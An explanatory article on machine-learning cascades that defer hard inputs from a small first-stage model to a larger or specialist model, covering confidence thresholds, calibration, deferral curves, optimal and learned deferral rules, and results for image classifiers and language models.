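# Cascades that send hard inputs to specialist models: deferral, mixture-of-experts gating and reliability

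## What is a cascade with specialist models?

A cascade is a sequence of machine-learning models in which a later model runs on an input only if an earlier one passes it on. Researchers call this deferral. The first model is small, uses little compute and runs on every input. If it does not defer an input, its own answer is final. The second model is larger or more specialised and uses more compute. It may be a generalist, trained on the whole range of inputs, or a specialist, which is much better on one part of the inputs than on the rest. For example, a classifier of bird species could follow a classifier of everyday photographs.

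Cascades go back to face detection, where Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, chained 38 classifiers so that the early ones, which needed little computation, rejected most of an image's background. The full chain used over 6,000 visual features, but the detector computed only about 10 for an average patch of the image. Engineers now build cascades from language models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports that, for scoring student work, a pair of Claude models cut cost by 76% and median waiting time by 61% compared with always running the larger one.

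### How the first stage decides

A classifier that chooses among $K$ answers first produces $K$ raw scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 4 for "cat", 1 for "fox" and 0 for "dog". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. For a blurrier photograph with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The answer is "cat" both times, but the top probability is lower for the second photograph. The simplest cascades use the top probability as the first stage's confidence and compare it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the first stage answers for the first photograph itself and defers the second as a low-confidence input. This test is a deferral rule, and some deferral rules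 work better than a fixed threshold on the top probability.

These numbers are only loosely probabilities. The exponential in softmax grows fast, so small changes in the scores can change the output a lot. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

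Language models need a slightly different score, because they produce a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own set of probabilities. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) measure how widely the probability is spread across alternatives for each token, average this over the tokens, and defer when the average is high. The student-scoring cascade used a cruder signal, a number the small model gave for its own confidence.

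### Routers, mixtures of experts and ensembles

Several other designs also use more than one model, and the literature does not clearly separate their names. For example, *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classifies cascades as a type of ensemble. In the narrower and more common usage, the designs differ in what makes the choice, when it is made, and how much computation each input requires.

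| Design | What decides | When | What runs on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The first stage's confidence, against a threshold | After the first stage has answered | One model if the first stage keeps the input, two if it defers |
| Router | A separate component that reads the input | Before any model has answered | The router and one model |
| Mixture of experts | A gate inside a single network, which learns together with the experts | Within the network, often at many layers and for each token | A few of the network's experts |
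| Ensemble | Nothing selects; a rule such as voting combines the answers | After every model has answered | All the models |

The most important difference between a cascade and a router is when they choose a model. A router predicts from the question alone which model will do well, and its choice is final. A cascade decides after seeing an actual answer. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a first answer that is very long and has a confidence of only 30%, information a router would not have when choosing. To get this information, the cascade must run the first model every time, and in the standard form it cannot skip a stage even when the question plainly belongs to the last one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) notes that production systems often combine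 routing and cascading.

A mixture of experts works at a much finer grain. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers with 32 experts in each. For every token, at every layer, the gate scores all 32 experts, runs the top 4 and mixes their outputs. Each expert is a small sub-network that could not answer a question alone. A mixture of experts does resemble routing, though, and *TensorOpera Router* (2024) treats a router over separate language models as a special case of a mixture of experts, with the router as the gate.

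### A worked example

A cascade might process 1,000 inputs with a first stage that uses 1 unit of compute per input and a second stage that uses 10. The first stage alone would get 850 right. Its confidence is above the threshold on 800 inputs, and it gets 760 of those right. It defers the other 200 to the second stage, which gets 150 right, so the cascade gets 910 right, or 91%. It uses 1,000 units for the first stage and 200 × 10 = 2,000 for the second, 3,000 in total. Running the second stage on every input would get 92% right but use 10,000 units. The cascade therefore uses 70% less compute, with accuracy one percentage point lower.

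The first stage already had 90 of the 200 deferred inputs right (850 minus 760), so deferral added 60 right answers. The second stage would have got 770 of the 800 kept inputs right, only 10 more than the first stage did, but its accuracy on those inputs doesn't affect the cascade because it never sees them. This is the argument for using a specialist as the second stage. A specialist that got 160 of the 200 deferred inputs right would bring the system to 92%, the same accuracy the generalist would reach on all 1,000 inputs, however badly the specialist did on the other 800.

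The 40 wrong answers among the kept inputs are confident errors, and improving the second stage cannot correct them. Even with a perfect second stage, this system's accuracy would be 96%.

A hard input is one that most of the models under comparison get wrong, which with two models means both, so the hard inputs are not quite the same as the 200 deferred ones. To count the hard inputs, we also assume, as Rabanser and colleagues do, that the first stage gets wrong every input the second stage gets wrong. The 1,000 inputs then divide as follows.

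| | First stage right | Only second stage right | Neither right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred (low confidence) | 90 | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| Kept | 760 | 10 | 30 | 800 |

The first stage keeps 30 of the 80 hard inputs, and it classifies 90 of the low-confidence inputs correctly. Low confidence describes one model's scores, while hardness depends on which models fail. The two overlap, since a quarter of the deferred inputs are hard, against fewer than 4% of the kept ones. But a classifier that has seen few pictures of a rare bird may well assign a score of 0.97 to a common species that looks similar.

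### Calibration and ranking

Whether confidence is a good signal depends partly on whether it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a model calibrated if about 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

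The other question is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

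A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidence 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96, and two wrong answers with confidence 0.94 and 0.92. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.956 and the accuracy is only 0.6. With bins a tenth wide, all five answers fall in the top bin, and the expected calibration error is 0.356, which is very poor. An engineer who set the threshold at 0.8, hoping for at least 80% accuracy on the kept answers, would keep all five, including the two wrong ones. A threshold of 0.95 would keep only the right answers, but the engineer would need labelled examples to find it.

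Confidences can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral. If all five answers get a confidence of 0.6, calibration is perfect because three of the five are right, but AUROC drops to 0.5 and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same constant 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to argue that calibration gets too much credit. They have a point about cascades, because the order of the confidences determines which inputs the first stage defers at any given rate. An engineer can correct for badly scaled confidences by moving the threshold, but not for a bad ranking.

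Real models often rank their answers well but are poorly calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it got about 5% of test images wrong. Its average confidence on those wrong answers was 80%, which is badly misleading as a probability of being correct, but its AUROC was 0.93. Guo and colleagues found that a newer 110-layer network was more accurate than a small 1990s-style one on a harder set of 100 classes, but also much more overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds good ranking and poor calibration in several open language models.

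The ranking is weaker when language models answer factual questions from memory. Yona and colleagues collect published AUROC values for this setting and find most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28%. In a cascade, the questions behind the discarded answers go to the second stage, so a first stage like this would reach a low error rate only by deferring many questions it had answered correctly.

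### The deferral curve

Raising the threshold in the worked example would send more inputs to the second stage. The deferral rate is the share of inputs deferred, and the deferral curve plots the system's accuracy against that rate. In the example, the curve runs from the first stage's accuracy of 85% at a rate of 0 to the second stage's 92% at a rate of 1. The threshold used there gives a rate of 0.2 and an accuracy of 91%.

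Each deferral adds 10 units, so cost rises linearly along the curve. At the right-hand end, the cascade defers every input and costs 11,000, which is more than the second stage alone because the cascade also runs the first stage, with no benefit.

Two reference lines help in reading the curve. Deferring at random gives a straight line between the curve's ends. At a deferral rate of 0.2, that line is at 86.4% accuracy, so deferring by confidence gained 4.6 points over random deferral in the example. An oracle, an imaginary selector that knows which model will be right, would defer only the 70 inputs that only the second stage gets right, and would reach 92% at a cost of 1,700. Rabanser and colleagues score a deferral rule by dividing the area between its curve and the random line by the area between the oracle's curve and the random line.

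The height of the curve depends on both models. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) relates a cascade's error rate $e$ to the deferral rate $r$ and the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the two stages in a way that makes this exact:

$$e = (1-r)\,e_1 + r\,e_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, E_1)$$

Here $D$ is 1 for a deferred input and 0 otherwise, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are 1 where the respective stage errs. The first two terms are the error of random deferral, 13.6% in the example. The covariances measure how strongly each stage's errors concentrate among the deferred inputs. The covariance is 0.034 for the second stage and 0.080 for the first, and the difference reduces the error to 9%. A good deferral rule selects inputs that the first stage gets wrong and the second stage gets right. AUROC measures only how well the rule identifies the first stage's errors, so *Is Escalation Worth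 It?* (2026) concludes that AUROC cannot settle a cascade's trade-off between cost and accuracy.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a model of 4 billion parameters to read reports of clinical trials and classify whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. This small specialist was the first stage of the cascade. The second stage was Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model that was not trained on the task and costs about eight times as much to run. Accuracy on 1,218 test questions was as follows.

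| Deferral rate | Deferring by confidence | Deferring at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (small model alone) | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| 10% | 93.35% | 92.18% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.66% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 91.14% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 90.11% |
| 100% (large model alone) | 87.52% | 87.52% |

The accuracy curve peaks at a deferral rate of 10%, above either model alone, but the gain is eight right answers and Li claims no reliable difference from the small model. Accuracy then falls, and from 30% on it is below random deferral. It falls because Gemma did worse than the small model on the questions where the small model had low confidence. At a deferral rate of 20%, the small model answered 179 of the 243 deferred questions correctly and Gemma answered 167. Poor calibration doesn't explain the fall, since the small model's confidence is well calibrated and its 427 most confident answers contain no error. An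 oracle that always chose the better model would have reached 95.73%, because Gemma was right on only 37 of the questions that the small model got wrong.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found such peaks when it tested cascades of models that check text for several types of false or unsupported statement. For three of the types, accuracy was highest when the first model deferred 20–30% of the items, but for another, any deferral lowered accuracy. A weak second stage can still be useful. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast decision model for a game defers to a slower reasoning model that gets only 69% of the test questions right alone. One fast model with an AUROC of 0.87 reached 82% accuracy when it deferred half of its decisions. For a stronger fast model, which had 86% accuracy alone, deferral was better than deferring at random but never better than using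 the fast model alone.

The student-scoring cascades had the opposite problem, because their second stage was capable but their first stage gave an uninformative confidence signal. With a small Gemini model as the first stage, the signal was so poor that the cascade agreed with human scorers measurably less than the large model alone did, even at the best threshold the experiment found.

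## When should the first stage hand an input over?

Suppose a machine that reads postcodes can pass a smudged envelope to a clerk. A misread envelope costs 1 unit, and the clerk's time costs 0.2. If the machine has a 90% chance of reading an envelope correctly, answering has an expected cost of 0.1, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected cost is 0.3, so it should pass the envelope to the clerk. C. Chow published the general rule in 1970. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs $c$, the machine should refuse whenever its chance of being right is below $1-c$. A cascade with a fixed confidence threshold applies Chow's rule, using the first stage's confidence as an estimate of its chance of being right.

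Chow's rule ignores the mistakes of the expert who takes over. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) formulate a more general problem that counts the model's errors, the expert's errors and a penalty for each hand-over. Without the expert's errors, this is Chow's problem. The omission matters in a cascade because the second stage is a specialist, which makes far more errors on some inputs than on others.

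### The optimal rule for two stages

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best deferral rule for two classifiers that an engineer has already trained and will not change. They minimise a risk with three parts:

$$R = P(\text{kept, first stage wrong}) + P(\text{deferred, second stage wrong}) + c \cdot P(\text{deferred})$$

The constant $c$ is the penalty for a deferral, measured in errors. With $c = 0.1$, ten more deferrals are worth making only if they prevent more than one error on average. Setting a maximum deferral rate instead leads to the same kind of rule, because under mild conditions each limit corresponds to some value of $c$. Lowering $c$ step by step traces out the best possible deferral curve.

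Let $\eta_1(x)$ be the chance that the first stage is right on input $x$, and $\eta_2(x)$ the chance that the second stage is. A cascade that keeps every input has a risk equal to the first stage's error rate. Deferring $x$ removes an expected error of $1 - \eta_1(x)$ and adds an expected error of $1 - \eta_2(x)$ plus the price $c$, so the risk changes by

$$(1 - \eta_2(x) + c) - (1 - \eta_1(x)) = \eta_1(x) - \eta_2(x) + c$$

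The decision on one input doesn't affect any other, so the total risk is the first stage's error rate plus the average of this quantity over the inputs, counting zero for those the first stage keeps. To make the total as small as possible, defer exactly the inputs for which the quantity is negative. The optimal rule is therefore to defer when

$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

A wrong decision about whether to defer $x$ raises the risk by $|\eta_1(x) - \eta_2(x) + c|$, so mistakes add little risk where the gain from deferral is close to the penalty $c$.

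A fixed classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so in the derivation the chance that it is right reflects uncertainty about the correct label. If seven annotators in ten would call a blurry animal a wolf, a model that answers "wolf" has a 0.7 chance of being right. In practice a deferral rule also has less information than the full input provides. If it uses only the first stage's scores, the relevant chance is the share of right answers among all inputs that get those scores.

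An example with two inputs shows how a confidence threshold can go wrong even when the first stage's confidence is perfectly calibrated. In this example, $c = 0.1$ and the second stage is a specialist.

| Input | Chance first stage is right | Chance specialist is right | Gain from deferral | Optimal rule | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.95 | +0.40 | Defer | Keep |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | Keep | Defer |

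The threshold keeps A because 0.55 is above 0.5, and defers B because 0.40 is below it. Both decisions are wrong, because the specialist has a 0.95 chance of being right on A but only a 0.20 chance on B. The expected number of right answers is 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75, against 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35 for the optimal rule, which defers A and keeps B. Both rules defer one input.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold that defers A also defers B. A threshold of 0.6 defers both inputs and yields 1.15 expected right answers, while a threshold of 0.3 defers neither and yields 0.95. After subtracting the charge for deferrals, both thresholds score 0.95, compared with 1.25 for the optimal rule. Better calibration can't help either, because the confidences in this example are already exact.

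### When confidence is enough

Thresholding $\eta_1$ works as well as thresholding $\eta_1 - \eta_2$ when both rank the inputs in the same order, because the two policies then defer the same inputs at every deferral rate. The simplest case is a second stage with the same error rate on every kind of input. If that rate is 10% and $c = 0.1$, the optimal rule is to defer whenever $\eta_1$ is below 0.8. Chow's rule is the special case of a second stage that is always right.

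Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden units as the first stage and a 56-layer network as the second. The second network was highly accurate, and the confidence threshold performed about as well as each of the more elaborate rules they tried.

The condition can hold even if the second stage also does worse on inputs that are hard for the first stage, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly. Suppose that between an easy input and a harder one, the first stage's chance of being right drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and the second stage's from 0.95 to 0.85. The gain from deferral rises from 0.15 to 0.25, so the harder input is still the better one to defer. This helps to explain why thresholds work well in many cascades that pair a small generalist with a larger one. The condition fails when the second stage's accuracy falls faster than the first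 stage's, because the gain from deferral then shrinks as inputs get harder.

Even when a threshold is the right kind of rule, its best value depends on the second stage. *Is Escalation Worth It?* derives the condition that the best threshold must meet. Deferring inputs whose confidence lies right at the threshold must raise accuracy just enough to justify the cost. An engineer can check this by running both models on labelled inputs near the threshold. If the second stage gets 70% of them right and the first stage 60%, the gain is 0.1, and the threshold is correct for $c = 0.1$. A search guided by this condition came within 0.07 percentage points of the accuracy that an exhaustive search found on the same data.

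### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the two orderings differ: the second stage is a specialist, some labels are random, or the test data do not match the training data. They built an image-classification experiment for each.

The specialist experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 119 of which are kinds of dog. The first stage was MobileNet V2, a small network trained on all the classes. The second stage was EfficientNet B0, a larger network trained on every dog photograph and a varying share of the others. It was a second generalist when that share was 100% and a dog specialist when it was 4% or 2%.

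They first measured how much a deferral rule could gain from information about the second stage. Their test rule, relative confidence, subtracts the first stage's top probability from the second stage's and defers when the difference is large. It runs both models on every input, so it saves no compute. When both models were generalists, it did little better than the ordinary threshold. With the specialists it did much better, because the threshold sent photographs the first stage was unsure about, including those of other things, to a model that could recognise only dogs.

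If the first stage is calibrated, one minus its confidence is the chance that it is wrong. Deferral helps only when the first stage is wrong and the second is right, and the chance of both can be much lower. An appendix to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* plots these two quantities against each other for ImageNet, and one minus the confidence systematically overestimates the chance that deferral will correct a wrong answer.

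To test label noise, the experimenters gave random labels to all the training images in 10 or 25 chosen classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then trained an 8-layer network and a 14-layer network. The first stage has low confidence on images from the noisy classes, so a threshold defers them. But if the label is a random draw from 100 classes, both models are right one time in a hundred, so deferring them doesn't improve accuracy. Rules that took account of the second stage were more accurate than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates. The same advantage appears in the appendix's comparison on Mini-ImageNet, with a 60% noise rate that comes with the dataset, and in a cascade of three networks on noisy CIFAR-100.

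The distribution-shift experiment used versions of CIFAR-100 in which some classes kept their 500 training images and the rest had only 50. The experimenters trained an 8-layer first stage and a 56-layer second stage, then tested them on the usual balanced set. With all 100 classes at full size, confidence worked about as well as any other deferral rule. With only 50 or 25 full-size classes, it fell behind. The larger network handled the rare classes better, so those images were the ones to defer, but the first stage's confidence did not identify them well.

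The 2023 paper describes the gains as significant, but Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, see little improvement over the standard threshold in the same image experiments. Both descriptions are defensible, because the gains vanish in ordinary settings and grow as the experimenters make the second stage narrower, the labels noisier or the classes more unequal. The threshold did worst when the second stage was a real specialist, and an engineer with two generalist models and clean data has little reason to expect a gain from replacing it.

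### Learning the rule from held-out data

The optimal rule depends on the second stage's chance of being right, but a cascade is meant to avoid running the second stage on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to predict the gain from handing an input over, using only the first stage's output. They call such rules post-hoc because this training happens after both classifiers are finished.

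An engineer first runs both classifiers once on a held-out set of labelled inputs. This is the only time the second stage has to process every input. From the results, the engineer computes a training target for each input, and the extra network learns to predict it. At run time, the cascade compares the prediction with $c$. The paper tries three targets.

- Diff-01 is 1 if only the second stage was right, −1 if only the first stage was right, and 0 if both were right or both wrong.
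- Diff-Prob is the probability that the second stage gave to the correct label, minus the probability that the first stage gave to it.
- MaxProb is the second stage's top probability, whatever the label. At run time the rule subtracts the first stage's confidence from the predicted value before comparing the result with $c$.

Suppose the first stage mistakes a photograph of a beagle for a foxhound, giving "foxhound" probability 0.5 and "beagle" 0.3. A dog specialist gives "beagle" 0.9. All three targets favour deferral. The Diff-01 target is 1, the Diff-Prob target is 0.6, and the MaxProb target is 0.9, which leaves 0.4 after the rule subtracts the first stage's confidence of 0.5.

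Now suppose the photograph shows a tractor. The first stage gives "tractor" 0.45, its top probability, and the specialist gives "mastiff" 0.8 and "tractor" 0.01. Diff-01 is −1 and Diff-Prob is −0.44, so the cascade would keep the input under either target. But MaxProb is 0.8, which exceeds the first stage's 0.45 by 0.35. That is more than $c = 0.1$, so under MaxProb the cascade would send the tractor to the dog specialist.

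When the researchers trained a specialist only on dogs, it was often highly confident on photographs of other things. The appendix recommends training the hand-over rule on the probability that the second stage assigns to the true label.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, Diff-01's prediction would equal the quantity in the optimal rule, $\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x)$. This is because the function that minimises the average squared error in predicting a number is the number's conditional average, and the average of the Diff-01 target at $x$ is the chance that the second stage is right minus the chance that the first stage is.

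In practice, the network takes as input the first stage's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of all its probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and an indicator of which class it chose, instead of the photograph. The indicator lets the network decide when to hand a photograph to the dog specialist, because if the first stage predicts "foxhound", the photograph probably shows some kind of dog, even if the breed is wrong. The network has two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units and trains in a few minutes.

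On ImageNet these learned rules beat the threshold when the second stage was a specialist, most clearly at low deferral rates. Diff-01 gave the clearest gains on the unbalanced CIFAR-100 data and also beat the threshold on Mini-ImageNet.

The same method failed in an intermediate case, when the researchers trained the specialist on 8% of the non-dog photographs. Diff-01 fitted its own training set well but did badly on the test set. A specialist with that much general training also gets a fair number of other photographs right, so it is harder to predict from the first stage's scores which of the two models will do better. The rule could also easily memorise accidental patterns, because with 1,000 classes the network just described has about 66,000 adjustable weights, and the held-out set contained only 10,000 photographs, or about ten per class. The researchers had already kept the network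 small and penalised large weights to prevent this.

The paper shows that the learned rule's risk exceeds the optimal risk by at most twice the root-mean-square error of the predicted gain. Part of that error comes from the network's limits, and the rest shrinks as the held-out set grows.

A learned rule can also be no better than the threshold even when it doesn't overfit. If nothing in the first stage's scores predicts where the second stage will fail, the best prediction of the second stage's accuracy is a constant. Subtracting the first stage's confidence from a constant gives the threshold rule again. Something similar happens if the second stage's probabilities are exactly the true ones. The first stage was already trained to estimate those, so the extra network can learn nothing new without new data.

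Soen and colleagues learn the rule differently, by reweighting the data for each model towards the inputs on which that model does well. In the simplest version, an input with expected loss $L(x)$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-L(x)/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reweighting. The ratio of the first stage's weight to the second stage's is then, up to a constant factor, $e^{(L_2(x) - L_1(x))/\gamma}$. This ratio is small exactly when the first stage's expected loss is much larger than the second stage's, so deferring when it is small is equivalent to the optimal rule.

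Ratios of this kind are practical because estimating one only requires training an ordinary probability classifier, and an engineer can then change the deferral rate without retraining it. The resulting rules were competitive with existing learned rules and more robust to several kinds of damaged data.

### What changes with language models

In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) applied Chow's rule and the learned rules to models that write text. The threshold then applies to a single score that summarizes the probabilities of all the tokens. Summing the log-probabilities makes the cascade defer long answers too often, and averaging them makes it defer short ones too often. The researchers also trained a rule on a fuller description of the token probabilities, with a target of 1 if the large model was right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise.

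They tested these rules on 17 datasets with two sizes of FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, and measured the area under the deferral curve. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the summed score was 2.6% worse than deferring at random, the average was 0.3% worse, and the learned rule was 10.4% better. On trivia questions, the summed score was 13.1% worse than random, the average was 3.6% better, and the learned rule was 15.5% better. Across all the datasets, the learned rule beat both simple scores on nine, tied with the better one on two and lost to it on six.

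These results don't separate two possible advantages of the learned rule, which had more detailed information about the first stage's uncertainty and also learned from the second stage's successes. *Is Escalation Worth It?* separates them by training two rules on the same inputs, one to predict only whether the current model is right and the other to predict the Diff-01 target. The experiment used a pool of eight language models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a cascade of at most two models gained over the best single model at the same budget. The embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the text of the question and the answer.

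| Benchmark | Best of five simple token scores | Token scores, predicting correctness | Token scores, Diff-01 | Embeddings, predicting correctness | Embeddings, Diff-01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
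| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Changing the target helped or made no real difference. With embeddings it added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks, which makes sense because the text of a question may reveal what the second model is good at. But the best simple score won on MMLU and SimpleQA, and the best learned rule led by less than one point on the other three benchmarks. The comparison favours the simple scores a little, since it picks the best of five after the fact. Still, a learned rule seems to be a small improvement when the models are generalists.

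The paper also gives a formula behind its warning that AUROC alone cannot settle a cascade's trade-off. Let $A_1$ be the confidence score's AUROC for the first stage's answers, and $A_2$ the same score's AUROC for the second stage's answers. If the accuracies of the two stages are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the gain over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

$$a_1(1 - a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1 - a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

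If the stages have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, with $A_1 = 0.9$ and $A_2 = 0.6$, the gain is 0.096 − 0.016 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If $A_2$ is also 0.9, the gain drops to 3.2 points, although the score finds the first stage's errors just as well. A score that mostly measures how difficult a question is for any model has a high $A_2$, so the cascade defers many questions that the second stage will also get wrong.

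The same effect appeared with simulated scores on competition mathematics, in cascades of up to three models. With $A_1$ fixed at 0.9, raising $A_2$ from 0.67 to 0.93 changed the average result from 3.9 points above random deferral to 1.1 points below it. With the real scores, allowing a third model rarely helped, and the largest average gain over two-model cascades was 0.43 points.

The target that Gupta and colleagues used also leaves something out. The optimal rule depends on the difference between the two chances of being right, which we can rewrite as

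$$\eta_2 - \eta_1 = P(\text{only second stage right}) - P(\text{only first stage right})$$

Their target captures the first term but omits the second, the chance that deferral replaces a right answer with a wrong one. That omission is harmless if the large model almost never fails where the small one succeeds. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports both terms for 250 school mathematics problems. Gemma 3 12B was right and Gemma 3 1B wrong on 20.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 8.8%. So deferral would have made the answer wrong on nearly one problem in eleven, even though the larger model has twelve times as many parameters.

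The same experiment used a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers from the small model disagree in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.871 for detecting the small model's errors but 0.734 for detecting useful deferrals, meaning problems that only the large model would get right. The second figure is lower because the small model's answers disagree just as much when the large model will also fail.

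Even so, deferring 56% of the problems by this score raised accuracy to 52.8%, above the 48.4% of the large model alone. About 4% of the deferred problems went from right to wrong. Sampling ten answers to every question made the cascade 39% more expensive than always calling the large model, but sampling five made it cheaper with similar accuracy.

To do better, a rule needs some estimate of whether the second stage will succeed. Pishehvar and colleagues report that a network trained on the small model's internal activations to detect useful deferrals raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895 on arithmetic problems. The test set had only 26 problems, though, and at a 30% deferral rate the number of right answers rose from 15 to 16. The researchers also tried predicting the large model's success from its recorded results on similar past questions. This gave an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic,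 where similar questions are almost always equally difficult, but 0.518 on the school problems, which is little better than guessing.

Warren and Dras had more success with a small separate model. They paired LLaMA-2 13B with LLaMA-2 70B and trained an 86-million-parameter model to predict the large model's confidence from the question alone. A second, simple classifier combined this prediction with probabilities read from the small model's internal layers. On MMLU, the area under the deferral curve was 0.529 for random deferral, 0.541 for the usual threshold, 0.544 for the classifier without the prediction and 0.554 with it. Giving the classifier the large model's real confidence would have raised the area to 0.559, so the prediction provided about two thirds of the possible gain.

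The prediction helped on three of the five datasets. On the other two, the classifier that used only the small model's internal layers was slightly better. The benefit looks larger when measured in compute. On MMLU, the combined rule matched the threshold's accuracy while deferring 12.5% of the questions instead of 20%. At matched accuracy, the estimated reduction in total compute ranged from 5.8% to 42.5%, depending on the dataset and the deferral rate.

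Dekoninck and colleagues extend the optimal rule to longer cascades, where the decision must also account for models after the next one. A weak third model may be worth running if the fourth is likely to succeed. They prove that a plain threshold is optimal only when the estimated quality and cost of the later models are the same for every question.

They tested the difference on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, and assumed that the cascade could run the correct tests on each proposed fix. Even though the cascade then knew whether its current answer was right, with ten models the threshold cascade scored 38.5 on the area under the curve of quality against cost, while the optimal cascade scored 53.2. A fix either passes or fails, so a threshold can only accept every fix or keep going until one passes. It cannot give up on a bug that the remaining models are also unlikely to solve.

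Their test with real specialists gave a different result. It used Qwen 2.5 models for mathematics and for programming, with a mixture of questions from the two subjects. The threshold cascade scored 47.0 and the optimal cascade 48.7, while a router scored 58.2. The subject is clear from the question, so the router could send it straight to the right specialist, but the first model's confidence in its answer was of little use to the cascades in choosing a specialist.

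## How can the first stage learn to recognise its own errors?

The deferral rules described so far all use a score from the first stage, and they work badly if that score ranks wrong answers above right ones. An engineer can look for a better score in the existing model, or retrain the model so that its ordinary confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more cleanly.

### What each signal costs

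| Signal | How to compute it | Extra cost per input | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Take the largest softmax probability | None | The model's probabilities |
| Margin | Subtract the second-largest probability from the largest | None | The model's probabilities |
| Token log-probability | Average the logarithms of the probabilities of the generated tokens | None | The token probabilities |
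| Agreement across samples | Generate several answers and measure how far they coincide | One full answer per extra sample | Only the answers |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | A few tokens | Only the answers |
| Activation probe | Apply a small trained classifier to the model's internal activations | Very small | The model's weights and labelled examples |

When there are more than two possible answers, the margin between the two highest probabilities gives information that the highest probability alone does not. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 have the same top value as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the margins are 0.02 and 0.25.

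Agreement across samples is the most expensive signal. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) draw $K$ answers, compute the entropy $H$ of the final answers, and use $1 - H/\log K$ as the score. Five identical answers score 1, five different answers score 0, and four identical answers plus one different answer score 0.69. Collecting these samples from all five candidate models on the MATH competition problems cost $77.88, about twice the $40.00 cost of running the most expensive candidate alone.

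Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute and is possible even when the model is available only through a provider's interface. But Warren and Dras note that stated confidence is often uninformative, especially in small models. Rabanser and colleagues tried two prompts on Gemma 2B, one asking it to respond with low confidence if uncertain and the other asking it to answer "N". Neither prompt reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, and the model often gave an ordinary answer where it should have given "N".

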